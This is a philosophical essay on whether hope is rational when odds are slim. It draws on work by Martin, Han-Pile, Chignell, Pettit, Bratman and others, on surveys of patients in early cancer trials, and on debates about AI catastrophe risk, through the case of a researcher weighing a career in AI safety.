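Darrel Moellendorf is one of the philosophers who require some minimum chance. *Hope and Reasons* (2020) gives the example of someone who hopes that Angela Merkel will become president of the United States. The constitution reserves the office for natural-born citizens, and nobody is likely to amend it for her. The hope is implausible, even though the outcome isn't strictly impossible.

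But Moellendorf names no figure, and he thinks the threshold varies with what a person forgoes by hoping. Courts similarly demand stronger evidence to imprison someone than to make them pay damages. If a patient loses little by hoping for a cure, a tiny chance may be enough. If hoping for victory leads a political campaign into a strategy that risks a crushing defeat, the hope needs better odds. In practice this comes close to Martin's test, because in both accounts the chance required depends on what the person gives up for the hopeful activities. Moellendorf adds a minimum chance for cases like Merkel's, and a moral condition that the outcome must not be evil. He says that Confederate patriots were wrong to hope that General Lee would win at Gettysburg, however good his chances were.

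His examples show how hope can do harm that is easy to overlook. A dying woman fantasises about recovery and never plans her estate. An activist turns down modest, achievable reforms because working for them would take time away from a more thorough change that will probably never come. People working on AI risk can make the activist's mistake. Someone whose heart is set on a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI might refuse to help with a dull accident-reporting rule that has a good chance of passing.

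Moellendorf also asks whether we should presume that a hope is unjustified until the hoper shows that its chance is good enough, or presume that it is justified until a critic shows otherwise. He favours the second presumption because hope can hold off anxiety and keep people working together. This seems right for the hope itself and for the activities that go with it and take little money or effort. Ines, for example, can look forward to a safe future without first proving that her hope is justified. But the presumption seems wrong for a plan that uses up her savings or someone else's money, since the costs that raise the threshold are also a reason to expect evidence from the person who wants to incur them.

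Moellendorf never treats hope as a duty, with one possible exception. Suppose action A would bring benefits of 100 at an opportunity cost of 20, with a 30% chance of success, and action B would bring benefits of 20 at a cost of 2, with a 70% chance. He subtracts the cost from the benefit and multiplies by the chance, which gives expected values of 24 for A and 12.6 for B. A is therefore the rational choice, but someone who shrinks from it because it will probably fail may need hope to do it.

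The sum is wrong for most real plans. It subtracts A's opportunity cost only when A succeeds, but a person gives up her alternatives by trying, whether or not she succeeds. Subtracting the full cost makes A worth 30 minus 20, which is 10, and B worth 14 minus 2, which is 12, so the person who shrank from A was right. The error matters a good deal for Ines, because she will have given up her other career whether or not humanity survives. The less likely a plan is to succeed, the more this mistake overstates its value.

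Moellendorf's point about people working together still holds after the correction. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two prisoners does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess they each serve five years instead of the one year they would have served if both had kept quiet. Large joint efforts can fail in the same way when each member works out that her own share makes almost no difference and doesn't take part. Moellendorf thinks that hope for the common result can give people a reason to join in that doesn't depend on this calculation. Such a reason would fit the case of Ines, whose share is tiny. But he grants that a sense of justice or solidarity could also provide one, and that acting on the hope can be dangerous if the others drop out. At most, then, the hope permits her to join, without showing that she would do more good in the effort than elsewhere.

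### The test as a list of questions

Most of what survives these disputes can go into a few questions, which Ines should put to each planned activity separately.

1. What outcome does the activity depend on, and what chance did the evidence give that outcome before she wanted to do this?
2. Will the activity make the outcome likelier? If so, by roughly how much?
3. If it won't, does it do her some other good, or belong to a way of living that she has reason to value?
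4. What will she and other people have given up for it if the outcome never comes?
5. Taking all her aims together, is she better off doing this than the best thing it would displace?
6. Would she have the same reason to do it if she did not hope for the outcome at all? If so, it may be worth doing, but it tells her nothing about whether the chance is good enough.
7. Since she began, has her credence gone up without new evidence?
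8. Would she do less of it if the chance were a tenth as large?

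## Whether people can choose to see slim odds as enough

Suppose Ines works through the questions and the answers favour a fair amount of hope. Hope would make her better at her job and easier to live with, and she has good reason to think it wouldn't change her estimate. But when she thinks about the 10%, all she sees is the 90% chance of catastrophe. The favourable answers are of little use to her if she can't change how she sees the odds.

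Martin's account implies that a person can choose this. Someone who takes the licensing stance shifts from seeing an outcome as possible but unlikely to seeing it as unlikely but possible. The odds are the same, but the emphasis changes. Andy and Red, the two prisoners who agree that their chance of escape is one in a thousand, differ in this way. Meirav also gives a more domestic example, which Milona quotes in *Finding Hope*. A man comes home thrilled with a lottery ticket. His wife wants the money as much as he does and agrees that the chance is one in a hundred thousand, but she looks at him with amused indifference.

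For Martin, coming to see slim odds as enough can be the last step in practical reasoning. In a passage quoted in Han-Pile's *Hope and Agency*, a patient notices that her odds are terrible and that dwelling on them will paralyse her with despair. She concludes that she had better attend to the fact that a cure is possible, and then goes on to "see the situation as she has concluded she needs to see it". The evidence determines that her chance of a cure is 1%, but only practical norms govern whether she sees that chance as permission to hope.

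Martin supports this by comparing it to looking at an abstract painting. Someone who has learned to see one bump as a hill and a smooth patch as a lake can then switch between seeing a landscape and seeing mere washes of colour, and can do so for a reward. Martin then considers a harder case, the duck-rabbit, a drawing that most people can see either as a duck or as a rabbit. She asks whether it could be rational to see it as a lamp post for a million dollars, and answers that this might be weird but could be entirely rational, as long as seeing it that way promoted a rational end.

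### What the will cannot do

Han-Pile thinks this answers the wrong question. Perhaps it would be rational to see a lamp post as something else for a million dollars, but nobody could do it. The painting makes the switch look easy because its shapes are vague enough to be seen in several ways. Most objects aren't, and someone who fails to see a lamp post as a lamp post has made a mistake, so how we see things should depend on evidence as well as convenience. She adds a parallel from *Hope as a Primitive Mental State* (Segal and Textor 2015), in which someone offered a million pounds to hope that an asteroid will not hit the earth might still not come to hope it.

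The lamp post comparison is weaker than it seems. Someone who saw a lamp post in the duck-rabbit would be misreading the drawing, but Bess makes no mistake when she sees 1% as a chance of a cure, because it is one. Moving from "only 1%" to "a real 1%" is much more like moving from the duck to the rabbit. Han-Pile herself grants that the shift does not change the estimate.

Her point about fear is better. A viewer who can't see the hills in a painting is only mildly annoyed, but a patient who can't see hope in a 1% chance faces the prospect of her own death. Han-Pile imagines a third patient, Chris, who hears the same figure as Alan and Bess, presumably wants the cure too, and despairs. He already treats the low number as a reason not to hope. Martin's reasoning might give Chris an excellent reason to try to see things differently, but it doesn't follow that he will succeed.

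Ordinary experience supports Han-Pile's view that we can influence our hopes up to a point but don't decide on them. People in love become much more hopeful over trifles that a friend would not notice. Someone who has lost hope may agree with every good reason she is given for it and end up more depressed, because she now feels hopeless in spite of those reasons. In Hesiod's version of the Pandora myth, hope sits in the jar with the other evils, and Han-Pile takes the curse to be that people can't give it up at will.

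In a footnote she also remarks that Martin doesn't separate hopeful thoughts, feelings and plans, although people control their plans far better than their feelings. This matters a great deal for applying the analysis to AI, because Bess's hopeful activities are mostly thoughts and feelings. If those are out of her control, telling her that she may hope doesn't help her much. Ines can decide to sign up for a course or design an experiment, but she can't decide to look forward to it.

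Martin also describes the licensing stance in two ways. She talks of seeing the probability as good enough, but she also defines hope partly by a judgement that there are sufficient reasons for hopeful activities. Ines can reach a judgement by going through the questions, much as she might conclude that her salary permits a certain rent, without any sudden change in how things look to her. If the stance is a judgement, then Han-Pile's doubts about seeing-as have little bearing on a career decision. The problem with this reading is that Ines could judge that a 10% chance permits a great deal and still feel no hope.

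### A dilemma for the person who succeeds

Han-Pile has a further argument, about a hoper who does manage the shift. It runs as follows.

1. On Martin's account, Bess gives herself permission to treat her attraction to a cure as a reason, because doing so serves her ends. For instance, it keeps her from despair.
2. Either Bess knows that this is why she does it, or she doesn't.
3. If she knows, she can see that self-interest produced the permission and that no new fact about the drug or the disease supports it. She will distrust her own motive. Since she also knows that she will very probably be disappointed, caution gives her a reason to withdraw the permission.
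4. If she doesn't know, she is mistaken about why she hopes. At best she lacks self-knowledge, and at worst she is lying to herself about the odds.
5. Martin presents hope as an exercise of rational agency, which excludes self-deception. So in neither case can Bess hope in the way that Martin describes.

In the AI case, suppose Ines thinks she believes a 10% chance of success is enough only because she can't bear the alternative. The permission she took from that belief may then no longer seem genuine to her.

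The best reply is Stonestreet's reading of Martin's analysis as a reconstruction of how a hope is justified, rather than a report of a decision. On this reading, Bess isn't deceived about her deliberation because she didn't deliberate, and so never told herself that she would treat a cure as worth planning for because doing so was convenient.

Han-Pile anticipates this reply. If the reconstruction has to be available to Bess while she hopes, the account makes hoping too intellectual, a result Martin also wants to avoid. If it only has to be available later, nothing guarantees that it played any part in the hope, and learning it may change how Bess remembers what she felt.

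This seems right as a criticism of a theory about what goes on in a hopeful person's head, but it is a much weaker objection to a procedure for judging hopes. An auditor can find that a payment followed the rules even if the clerk who made it wasn't thinking about them. In the same way, Ines can ask whether a hope she already has is justified without supposing that it came from her answers.

The third step is also weaker than it looks. Someone who takes Sundays off to avoid burning out knows she made the rule for her own convenience, and it is still a good rule. Examining Bess's permission would undermine it if it were a claim about the drug, but it isn't one. The suspicion is more justified when a lot of money or time depends on the permission. If Ines's only reason for a twenty-year plan were that it kept her cheerful, she ought to distrust it.

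### Hopes that persist against judgement

A person can also hope while judging that she shouldn't. Philosophers call this recalcitrant hope, and Milona and Stockdale use it against Martin. One of their cases, from Luc Bovens, is a man at a car race who catches himself fantasising about a spectacular crash and wanting to sit near the part of the track where one is most likely. He hopes for a crash and is deeply ashamed of it. The other is someone who strongly hopes to get back together with an abusive former partner and thinks doing so would be terrible. Neither person is ready to defend the hope, so neither meets Martin's fourth condition.

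Theories of emotion faced the same problem. Some philosophers used to hold that fear includes a judgement that something is dangerous. But many people who fear flying judge that it is safe, and it is implausible that they all hold contradictory beliefs. Most philosophers of emotion gave up the theory. Many now compare emotions to perception, since a stick half in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. Milona and Stockdale think hope works the same way, so an outcome can look encouraging to someone who judges that it isn't.

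Martin could answer that these are hopes in a lesser sense, since she reserves the full sense for hopes that people endorse. Milona and Stockdale find this ad hoc, because nobody defended the judgement theory of fear by saying that the nervous flyer isn't afraid in the fullest sense. Their objection is convincing as a point about what the word "hope" covers.

Stonestreet, who is friendlier to the analysis, raises a related puzzle. Alan might say, "I can't help hoping that this drug will provide a cure after all." On Martin's account, the desire is the only part of hope that Alan can't help. Perhaps he means only that he badly wants a cure, but then it is unclear why he talks about hoping. Perhaps he suffers from weakness of will. Or perhaps his hope fails to promote his ends, in which case Martin should be able to say which ends those are.

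The answer probably depends on what Alan is doing. If he keeps booking holidays for next year that he thinks he shouldn't book, the problem seems to be weakness of will, because he could stop. If pictures of recovery merely come into his head, he is more like the nervous flyer, and there is no failure of will to explain. Ines might also be like the nervous flyer when she thinks about her own importance. She may have concluded that a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the decisive difference doesn't permit any plan that depends on it, and still get a small thrill at the thought. She can leave the thrill alone as long as it doesn't influence her budget.

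Segal and Textor complain more broadly that Martin's account suffers from "excessive reflectiveness", as Han-Pile reports. People often act on hopes without being ready to justify what they do. In their view, hope often grows without any decision by the person who has it. They treat it as a primitive mental state, one that can't be defined in terms of other states such as belief and desire, although its role in the mind can be described.

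Dentsoras (2026), in *The Complex Theory of Hope*, replies that if hope were primitive, hopeful people couldn't describe or justify it, just as they can't justify the experience of a colour, but they usually can. It seems true that they usually can, but this doesn't show that everyone who hopes has a justification ready, so Segal and Textor can still maintain their point about hope in general.

### Steering attention

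Even if nobody can simply decide to hope, a person may be able to influence whether they hope over a few months. Chignell (2022), in *The Focus Theory of Hope*, gives the clearest account of how. He thinks that to hope for an outcome, a person must want it, take it for granted that it is possible, and be disposed to focus on it so that its possibility stands out more than anything that counts against it. When something else stands out more, such as the long odds or the danger, Chignell says that it "swamps" the possibility, meaning that it dominates the person's attention. Red, in *The Shawshank Redemption*, still believes that escape is possible, but he focuses on how unlikely it is.

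Swamping explains some awkward cases. A man sees that a friend has cigarettes and would share them. He badly wants one, but he remembers promising his spouse that he wouldn't smoke. The promise stands out for him, so although he wants to smoke and knows that he could, he doesn't hope to. The ashamed man at the racetrack knows that a crash would be terrible, but the possibility still grips him, so he hopes for one and wishes that he didn't. Such recalcitrant hope is no problem for Chignell, because he doesn't require a hoper to endorse anything.

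Milona's rival account in *Finding Hope* also does without a licensing stance. On this account, a desire becomes a hope when the belief that the outcome is possible directly influences it. A diner who takes dessert for granted starts hoping for pie when she hears that the kitchen often runs out, and she tries to catch the waiter's eye. A person in despair has both the belief and the desire, but the belief does not directly influence the desire. Chignell objects that Red might watch Andy dig behind the toilet month after month and act just as if escape could happen, yet still despair of it.

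For someone in Ines's position, the useful part of Chignell's theory is its distinction between hope, a disposition, and hoping, an episode of attention. On a good day with Andy, Red may hope for a minute without having the hope. People can sometimes control the episodes directly. Chignell imagines grudgingly keeping a promise to think positively about a student's job interview, while not caring much whether she gets the job. Repeatedly controlling the episodes can also shift the disposition. As he puts it, "if you mindfully control your hoping, you can slowly change your hopes."

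This is more believable than the idea that people can switch hope on or off for practical reasons. It also means Martin's test is still useful, since someone who can gradually cultivate a hope or let it fade needs to know which to do. Chignell doesn't think people always have this control. Sometimes a desire is so strong that it commands a person's attention, although even then she may have some control over which side of the matter she dwells on. Chris, who has just heard how unlikely the drug is to work, may not have even that much control.

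Chignell warns that someone whose attention is always on winning the lottery will tend to neglect likelier sources of money, and that a beginner with a fervent hope of getting down an expert ski slope may end up paralysed. But he allows that very ill patients may gain a lot from cultivating a fervent hope to survive. This suggests that Ines should turn her attention towards humanity's 10% chance and away from her own 1 in 10,000 chance. Thinking about how governments might agree on a ban could show her something worth doing, whereas dwelling on how she might personally save everyone is more likely to make her turn down useful work that somebody else would get the credit for.

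Dentsoras adds a reason to be careful with this method. He holds that hope emerges from the way beliefs, desires and mental images connect and act on one another, often without the person realising it. Two patients could accept the same odds, know of the same treatments and have similar pictures of recovery, and only one of them might link these into hope. A cancer patient may take heart from news of an antibody treatment for a different cancer, or lose hope after several days of extreme pain, though her odds haven't changed in either case.

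The connections can also form loops. Thinking of a way to succeed strengthens the belief that success might come. That belief brings more vivid images of success, which suggest further ways to achieve it. Dentsoras values these loops for helping people who are seriously ill or depressed. They would also explain how evenings spent imagining a safe future could raise Ines's estimate. If she uses Chignell's method, she should write down her estimate first and make a new one from the evidence a few months later.

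Dentsoras's theory is harder to assess than Chignell's. Whenever two people share every belief and desire but only one of them hopes, he can say that the connections differ. Without an independent way of finding those connections, this comes close to restating the puzzle. But his claim that much of the process happens outside our awareness is plausible enough, and it counts against Martin's picture of a patient reasoning her way to a new view of the odds.

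### What patients in early trials report

Cancer patients considering early-phase trials are the closest thing to a natural test of this, since Martin drew Alan and Bess from people like them. The best survey is *A study of motivations and expectations of patients seen in phase 1 oncology clinics* (Dolly, Kalaitzaki and colleagues, 2016). Of the patients who came for a first appointment at a trials unit in Sutton, England, between 2012 and 2015, 396 filled in a questionnaire before seeing a doctor and 301 filled in another afterwards. Typically, between 4% and 20% of patients in such trials respond to the drug.

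Before the appointment, 43% of those who answered expected their tumours to shrink and 51% said they didn't know. Afterwards, 47% expected shrinkage. They did learn other things from the appointment, as the share who knew they would have to come to hospital every week rose from 50% to 93%. Dolly and colleagues thought the question about a cure too sensitive to ask before the appointment. When they asked it afterwards, 14% expected the trial to cure them, 49% didn't, and 37% didn't know.

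Many of these patients were therefore unlike Bess, who knows her odds exactly. If they hoped, they based their hope on a mistaken estimate, which violates theoretical norms. But some patients came closer to her. Asked about their reasons for considering a trial, 299 patients gave tumour shrinkage the highest possible rating, while only 164 said that they expected it. Even if the 299 included all 164 and everyone who skipped the question about expectations, at least 123 patients were strongly motivated by a result that they did not say they expected. Most of them presumably answered "do not know", which is very different from giving a cure a 1% chance.

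Two smaller surveys recorded patients' motives after they had consented to a trial. *Patient motivations surrounding participation in phase I and phase II clinical trials* covers 38 patients, and *Patients in phase I trials of anti-cancer agents in Japan* (Itoh, Sasaki and colleagues, 1997) is based on replies from 32.

| Survey | Personal benefit as a motive | Helping others as a motive |
|---|---|---|
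| Dolly and colleagues | 84% gave tumour shrinkage the top rating | 38% gave it the top rating |
| *Patient motivations surrounding participation in phase I and phase II clinical trials* | 89% called possible benefit very important | 17% gave it as a reason |
| Itoh and colleagues | 19% | 6% |

The low Japanese figures may be partly due to the wording, since that survey used a simple multiple-choice form and the English one let patients rate every motive separately. Still, in all three surveys, more patients named their own benefit than named helping others. Alan, who says he joined for the sake of future patients, gives a less common reason than Bess does.

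Interviews separate hope from expectation more clearly than these questionnaires do. In *Integration of palliative care into phase I oncology trials*, a patient says, "I hope – expectations are something else – I hope it works". She adds that she knows she can't recover, so she must be hoping for more time or better health, and the odds of those are different. *Mitigating the impact of study-start delays in clinical trials for rare disorders* describes people waiting for a trial in PKAN, a rare disease that damages the brain. All hoped that the drug would help, and some hoped for a cure, but most had low expectations because brain damage is irreversible. They admitted that their hope might be too optimistic and said that it helped them endure hard times.

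Interview findings vary. In *Trusting relationships between patients with non-curative cancer and healthcare professionals*, most patients expected the trial to extend their lives. Some took the high price of the drugs as a sign that they were better than standard care, and one put the cost at £30,000 a year. Those patients estimated their chances of benefiting as high, so explaining their hope doesn't require anything like Martin's shift of view.

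So some people combine a low credence with a hope that matters a great deal to them, which refutes the view that strong hope requires an optimistic estimate. This doesn't favour Martin over her critics, because Chignell, Han-Pile, and Milona and Stockdale all allow the combination, as does the older definition. The studies also don't show how the patients came to hope. The review *Hope and meaning-making in phase 1 oncology trials* concludes that they "choose optimism", but one participant said "the fact that there was hope, we grabbed it with both hands", which sounds more like accepting something that had already turned up.

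To test whether people can shift their view for practical reasons, researchers would need to tell everyone the same odds, ask some of them to practise attending to the possibility of success, and then measure their hopes and their estimates separately. They would also need to recruit people like Chris, because patients who come to a trials clinic have mostly found some way of living with the odds already. In Sutton, 72% of these patients were willing to join a trial before speaking to a doctor there.

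## Planning for success without relying on it

Ines has to decide what to plan even on days when she can't make herself feel hopeful. Hoping for something puts some limits on a person's plans. Mason (2021), in *Hoping and Intending*, imagines a contestant who says she hopes to win a competition but has bought a ticket home for a day before the final round, and can't afford another. Either she is confused or she doesn't mean it. On Mason's account, to hope for something is to value it, regard it as uncertain and shape one's intentions around it, though not necessarily to strive for it.

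The contestant could also go wrong by spending the prize money before the final. With a slim chance of winning, she can reasonably make plans somewhere between booking an early ticket home and spending the prize. Philosophers disagree about where in that range her plans should fall, and in particular about whether a hopeful person should plan as if she were going to succeed.

### Pursuing, preparing and relying

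Someone pursues an outcome when she does things that make it more likely. She prepares for it when she makes arrangements that would let her use it if it happened. She relies on it when she makes plans that will fail badly if it doesn't happen.

Bess pursued a cure by enrolling in the trial, and she can do little more to pursue it than turn up for her doses. She prepares for one by asking her employer to keep her job open until the autumn. She would be relying on one if she let her life insurance lapse because she expected to live for decades. If the drug fails, the request will have done her almost no harm, but the lapsed policy, like the mortgage, would cost her family a great deal.

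Reliance works a little differently for Ines, because a catastrophe would remove most of the harm a bad plan could do her. If she takes out a thirty-year mortgage and AI kills everyone in year twelve, nobody is left to owe the debt or suffer from it. Relying on humanity's survival therefore adds little risk for her, at least if the catastrophe is extinction.

She can't safely rely on her own project succeeding. By her earlier estimates, no AI company uses her team's software in 900 of the 1,000 futures in which humanity survives. In those 900, she is alive but the project she spent her thirties on has failed. Her savings and other skills are for those futures, and for whatever years come before the catastrophe in the futures where humanity doesn't survive.

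A pessimist can also rely on the catastrophe happening. If Ines cashes in her pension because she gives humanity only a 10% chance of surviving, her plan fails badly in the outcome she is working for. It might be reasonable for her to save less than a colleague who expects to live to ninety, but saving nothing comes close to relying on the catastrophe.

### Acting as if success were likely

Cognitive resolve, the rival account of strong hope, gives different advice. Pettit (2004), in *Hope and Its Place in Mind*, starts from a tip for people having a house renovated. If the builder quotes $100,000, they should make all their other decisions as if the bill will be $110,000. They set aside what they actually believe and let the more cautious figure guide them, which protects them from overspending on things like curtains.

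Pettit thinks strong hope does the same with a good prospect. Someone who believes her chances are poor may lose heart and stop trying. To prevent this, she acts as if the outcome will happen, or has a good chance of happening. In his example, which uses the same figure as Ines's, many people find a 10% chance so depressing that they put in less effort, and their real chance drops below 10%. Someone who takes heart gives success "the 10 percent chance it really has".

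The assumption also keeps people steady. Ines reads about AI every day, and new results move her estimate of humanity's chance to 7% some weeks and 13% others. If her effort followed her estimate, she would get very little done. Pettit denies that this is self-deception, because the hoper can say openly that she is setting the evidence aside for practical reasons. He extends the idea to groups, whose members each act as if the others will do their part and the joint effort will work. Groups fall apart when members go back to their private, usually gloomier estimates.

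Milona and Stockdale report Martin's reply that hopeful patients like Bess admit the odds are terrible but insist that a cure is possible, and that they tend to "hope for the best, plan for the worst". If Bess were showing cognitive resolve, she would instead admit the odds and ask everyone not to think about them.

Pettit could answer that some people do behave as he describes. He notes that a hoper may refuse to go through the evidence with a friend because she knows her hope might not survive it. Martin has probably shown only that Pettit's account doesn't fit Bess. But refusing to look at the evidence is a problem for anyone whose plan depends on the odds. In *Inquiring About the Future*, Vazard (2024) argues that a rationally hopeful person has to keep inquiring into whether the outcome will happen. That seems right for Ines, who can't tell whether the odds still permit her plan if she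 has stopped checking that they are still 10%.

The comparison with the builder also fails when the assumption turns out to be wrong. A homeowner who plans for $110,000 and gets a bill for $100,000 has $10,000 left over. If Ines's team plans as if AI companies will adopt its software, it hires support staff and signs a five-year lease, and in 95 cases out of 100 it has to get out of both. Cognitive resolve leaves people exposed to the kind of loss that precaution prepares them for. It could be worse in a group, because when everyone has agreed to act as if the project will work, a person who asks about a backup plan looks disloyal.

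Pettit's idea is still useful on a smaller scale. The advice about the builder applies only to decisions about the renovation. Ines could likewise act as if an experiment will work while she is running it, because someone who expects a bug to be unfixable probably won't find it. When she reviews the budget every few months, she should go back to the 5% estimate.

### Intending what one does not expect

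Ines can seriously plan to succeed with the real odds in view if Michael Bratman is right that people can intend to do something without believing that they will do it. Some philosophers disagree, holding that an intention is at least partly such a belief. Most of this debate starts from Bratman's work on planning. Holton (2009), in a set of lecture notes titled *Velleman on Intention*, mentions Bratman's example of a man who finds a fallen tree blocking his drive. The man intends to move it, though he doubts that he is strong enough. He can then plan to drive to work if he moves it and to call a tree company if he doesn't.

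On Bratman's view, this is an intention because of how it constrains the man's other plans. He has to take the necessary steps, such as finding a rope, and he can't also plan something that would prevent him from moving the tree. He doesn't need to believe he will succeed, but he must not believe he will fail, which could be a problem for someone who gives her project a 5% chance of succeeding.

Rioux defends a view like Bratman's in *Hope: A Solution to the Puzzle of Difficult Action* (2024). Her opponents, chiefly Berislav Marušić, think that seriously deciding to do something difficult involves believing that one will do it, even against the evidence, as long as success is up to oneself. Rioux describes a woman who decides to run a marathon despite a long record of giving up on exercise. The woman hopes to run it, without believing either that she will or that she won't. Her hope keeps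 her attention on the possibility, which helps her think of ways to make it happen. She tries different training plans, finds a running partner and hires an expensive coach.

Believing she will succeed could make the marathon runner less likely to do so. Rioux gives the example of someone who has resolved to quit coffee and is already sure he will, so he sees little reason to get rid of his espresso machine or walk the long way round to avoid a café. The runner doesn't trust herself, so she pays for the coach. She can also save for next year's race in case she misses this one, as long as she can still afford the coach.

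Rioux also thinks such a person should be careful about what she promises. A man who has often failed to quit smoking nearly sets his house on fire with a cigarette, and his partner wants him to promise that he will stop. Rioux says he shouldn't promise, because a promise invites someone else to rely on him and he can't yet believe he will succeed. He should say that he has decided to quit and hopes to succeed. Ines owes her husband the same honesty if she asks him to move abroad for her project.

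The runner's success depends almost wholly on her own willpower, whereas Ines needs companies and governments to cooperate, so even Marušić's argument doesn't justify Ines in believing that she will succeed. The runner also has an open mind about whether she will succeed, but Ines is 95% sure that no AI company will use her software. If that amounts to believing that none will, Ines breaks Bratman's rule.

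Whether someone can intend to succeed at a project that will probably fail depends on what belief is. Holton, in *Partial Belief, Partial Intention* (2008), thinks philosophers have framed the question of intention and belief wrongly by considering only all-out belief. On his definitions, which Archer sets out in *Do We Need Partial Intentions?*, someone all-out believes a claim if she treats it as a live possibility and doesn't treat its opposite as one. If she treats both as live possibilities, she only partially believes it. Ines only partially believes that her project will fail, since she still treats success as a live possibility. So she can intend to succeed with a 5% chance of success, and probably with much lower odds.

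Holton thinks that intentions can be partial too. In his example, his library books are so overdue that the library will suspend his borrowing rights unless he returns or renews them today. He could drop them off after a seminar, but he knows he will probably forget and cycle straight home. He could renew them online, but the password is on a scrap of paper at home. So he sets off for the seminar with both the books and his laptop. His intentions to return the books and to renew them are both partial, because each serves the same end as the other.

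Archer thinks that ordinary intentions can handle the case. He rejects the description that Holton simply intends to return or renew the books, because then Holton could leave the laptop at the office without making a mistake. Instead, Archer says that Holton intends to try to return them and also intends to try to renew them. This is simpler, although "trying" covers anything from a single phone call to years of sacrifice. On either account, Holton has to carry both the books and the laptop. Similarly, if Ines sees two routes to getting her software used, through companies that choose it or regulators who require it, she has to do some work on each for as long as she keeps both plans. That is a real burden, and at some point she should drop a route.

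These accounts fit her software better than they fit humanity's survival, because it would be odd for one researcher to say that she intends humanity to survive. Her hope for survival can still guide her plans. Suppose she builds her software by day and in the evenings takes well-paid work lobbying against the rules that would require companies to use it. She could finish every task on her list and still be working against her hope. Mason's account explains what is wrong, because on that account her hope shapes her intentions without being one of them.

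### Keeping a backup plan

Holton's second plan is another way of reaching the same end. People also need plans in case they don't reach it, and here Rioux draws on the philosopher Sarah Paul's article *Plan B*. Paul's main character, Sonia, who is modelled on the US Supreme Court justice Sonia Sotomayor, wants to become a lawyer and then a federal judge, but has good reason to doubt that she will. If the career fails, she would like to have children and stay at home with them for a few years, so she pays to freeze her eggs.

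If Sonia believed she was going to be a judge, the money for a backup would be wasted. Paul concludes that people with difficult goals should be agnostic about success, because a backup is worth paying for only if they are. She distinguishes planning *for* a legal career, as Sonia does, from planning *on* one, which would mean relying on it.

Sonia is committed to the legal career now, and to children only if the career fails. So she must do what the career requires, but need only keep the option of having children reasonably open. The difference also affects what she can ask of other people. She could ask her parents to save for her law school fees before any school has admitted her, but it would be much less reasonable to ask them to move house in case she one day needs a babysitter.

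Ines could have a backup of either kind. If companies ignore her software, she could work toward the same end through regulation. Or she could keep up her old contacts in hospital computing, which would give her an income but wouldn't address the risk from AI. She probably needs the second kind more than she would like to admit, given the 900 futures in which humanity survives without her software. Humanity itself has no backup of either kind, so "plan for the worst" can't mean quite the same thing for her as for a patient who writes a will.

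Paul limits her argument to goals that aren't morally urgent, and someone might object that averting catastrophe is urgent enough that Ines should put everything into it. The urgency does make each hour and dollar she holds back a greater loss. But it also makes it more important that she can still afford to do the work in eight years, and a modest reserve helps with that.

A more practical worry is that making a backup plan reduces effort. In experiments published in 2016, Jihae Shin and Katherine Milkman gave people sentences to unscramble and offered a reward, such as a free snack, for doing well. Some participants first had to think of other ways to get free food later that day in case they missed out. Those participants did worse, apparently in part because they wanted the reward less.

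This is less worrying for Ines than it sounds. Someone who has thought of another way to get a snack has less need to win one, so she understandably tries less hard. A job in hospital computing would pay Ines's rent without making humanity any safer, so it gives her no reason to care less about humanity's survival. If having that backup did weaken her effort, she might suspect that she mostly wanted the salary or the reputation. A short task with a snack at stake also can't show what happens over ten years, when fear of ruin may hurt someone's work more than a sense of safety does. Still, the finding gives her some reason to settle the backup early, spend little on it, and not think about it again until a set date.

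### Dying with dignity

The people most pessimistic about AI have their own version of this argument. On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky published a post announcing that his Machine Intelligence Research Institute had a new strategy, "death with dignity". The date and the title were partly a joke, but he was serious about most of the rest. He thought humanity's chance of survival was so close to zero that doubling it would leave it at about zero, and that people who thought only about survival would find it hard to keep working. The institute later put policy and communication ahead of research.

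He proposed that people aim instead to raise the log odds of survival, which he called helping humanity to die with more dignity. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99 and a 2% chance is odds of 2 to 98. The second odds are 2.02 times the first. In base 2 logarithms, each doubling of the odds counts as one bit, so going from 1% to 2% adds log₂(2.02), or about 1.01 bits.

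| Change in humanity's chance | Percentage points gained | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| 1% to 2% | 1 | 1.01 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 1.17 |
| 50% to 51% | 1 | 0.06 |

The table shows why measuring progress in bits could help someone who has lost heart. Going from a 0.1% to a 0.2% chance of success counts as much as going from 1% to 2%, so there is always something worth doing, however bad things look. The measure is slightly misleading, though, because the second step saves humanity in ten times as many futures.

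Comparing projects by their average gain in bits can also mislead people. Suppose humanity's chance is 1%, and a donor can fund one of two projects. The first would certainly raise the chance to 2%. The second has a one in ten chance of raising it to 50%, and otherwise does nothing. The second leaves humanity with an overall chance of 5.9%, nearly three times as high as the first does. But the first looks better in bits, because it gains 1.01, while the second gains 6.63 one time in ten, which averages 0.66. The donor can avoid the mistake by working out the overall chance first and then converting it to bits, which gives the second project a gain of 2.6 bits.

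Changing the units doesn't make Ines's own share larger. If her work raises humanity's chance from 9.99% to 10%, it adds about 0.0016 bits.

Martin's account permits but doesn't require someone to adopt Yudkowsky's goal of raising the odds of survival. Like Alan with his future patients, she would have an aim she can expect to achieve. Yudkowsky also advises people not to set their hearts on surviving, which seems sensible for anyone who would only be hurt by that larger hope. But raising the odds is worthwhile only because survival is valuable, so someone who works for a slightly better chance still treats the value of survival as her reason. On Martin's account, that leaves her closer to hoping than the word "dying" suggests.

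### Playing to your outs

Jeffrey Ladish answered within days in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). He accepted the bleak odds for the sake of argument and shared the aim of raising the log odds, but he disliked the frame of mind. The phrase "dying with dignity" makes most people think of terminally ill patients who have stopped fighting, and he found it depressing.

He preferred an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which an "out" is a card that would still let a losing player win if she drew it. A good player who is far behind works out which draws could save her and plays so that she can win if one of them comes. She admits that she will probably lose, but, as he wrote, "hope and long odds aren't mutually exclusive." A player in her position is tempted to limit the damage instead, but that usually just means losing more slowly.

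This is very close to what Martin's account permits. The player wants to win, bases her estimate on the evidence, and treats the small chance as enough to plan around. How she plays also affects whether a good draw will help her. Ladish wrote that he had detached his "grimometer", which sounds as if he had stopped paying attention to the odds. Martin would have no objection if he meant that he no longer lets his mood follow them, but Vazard would object if he had stopped updating his estimate.

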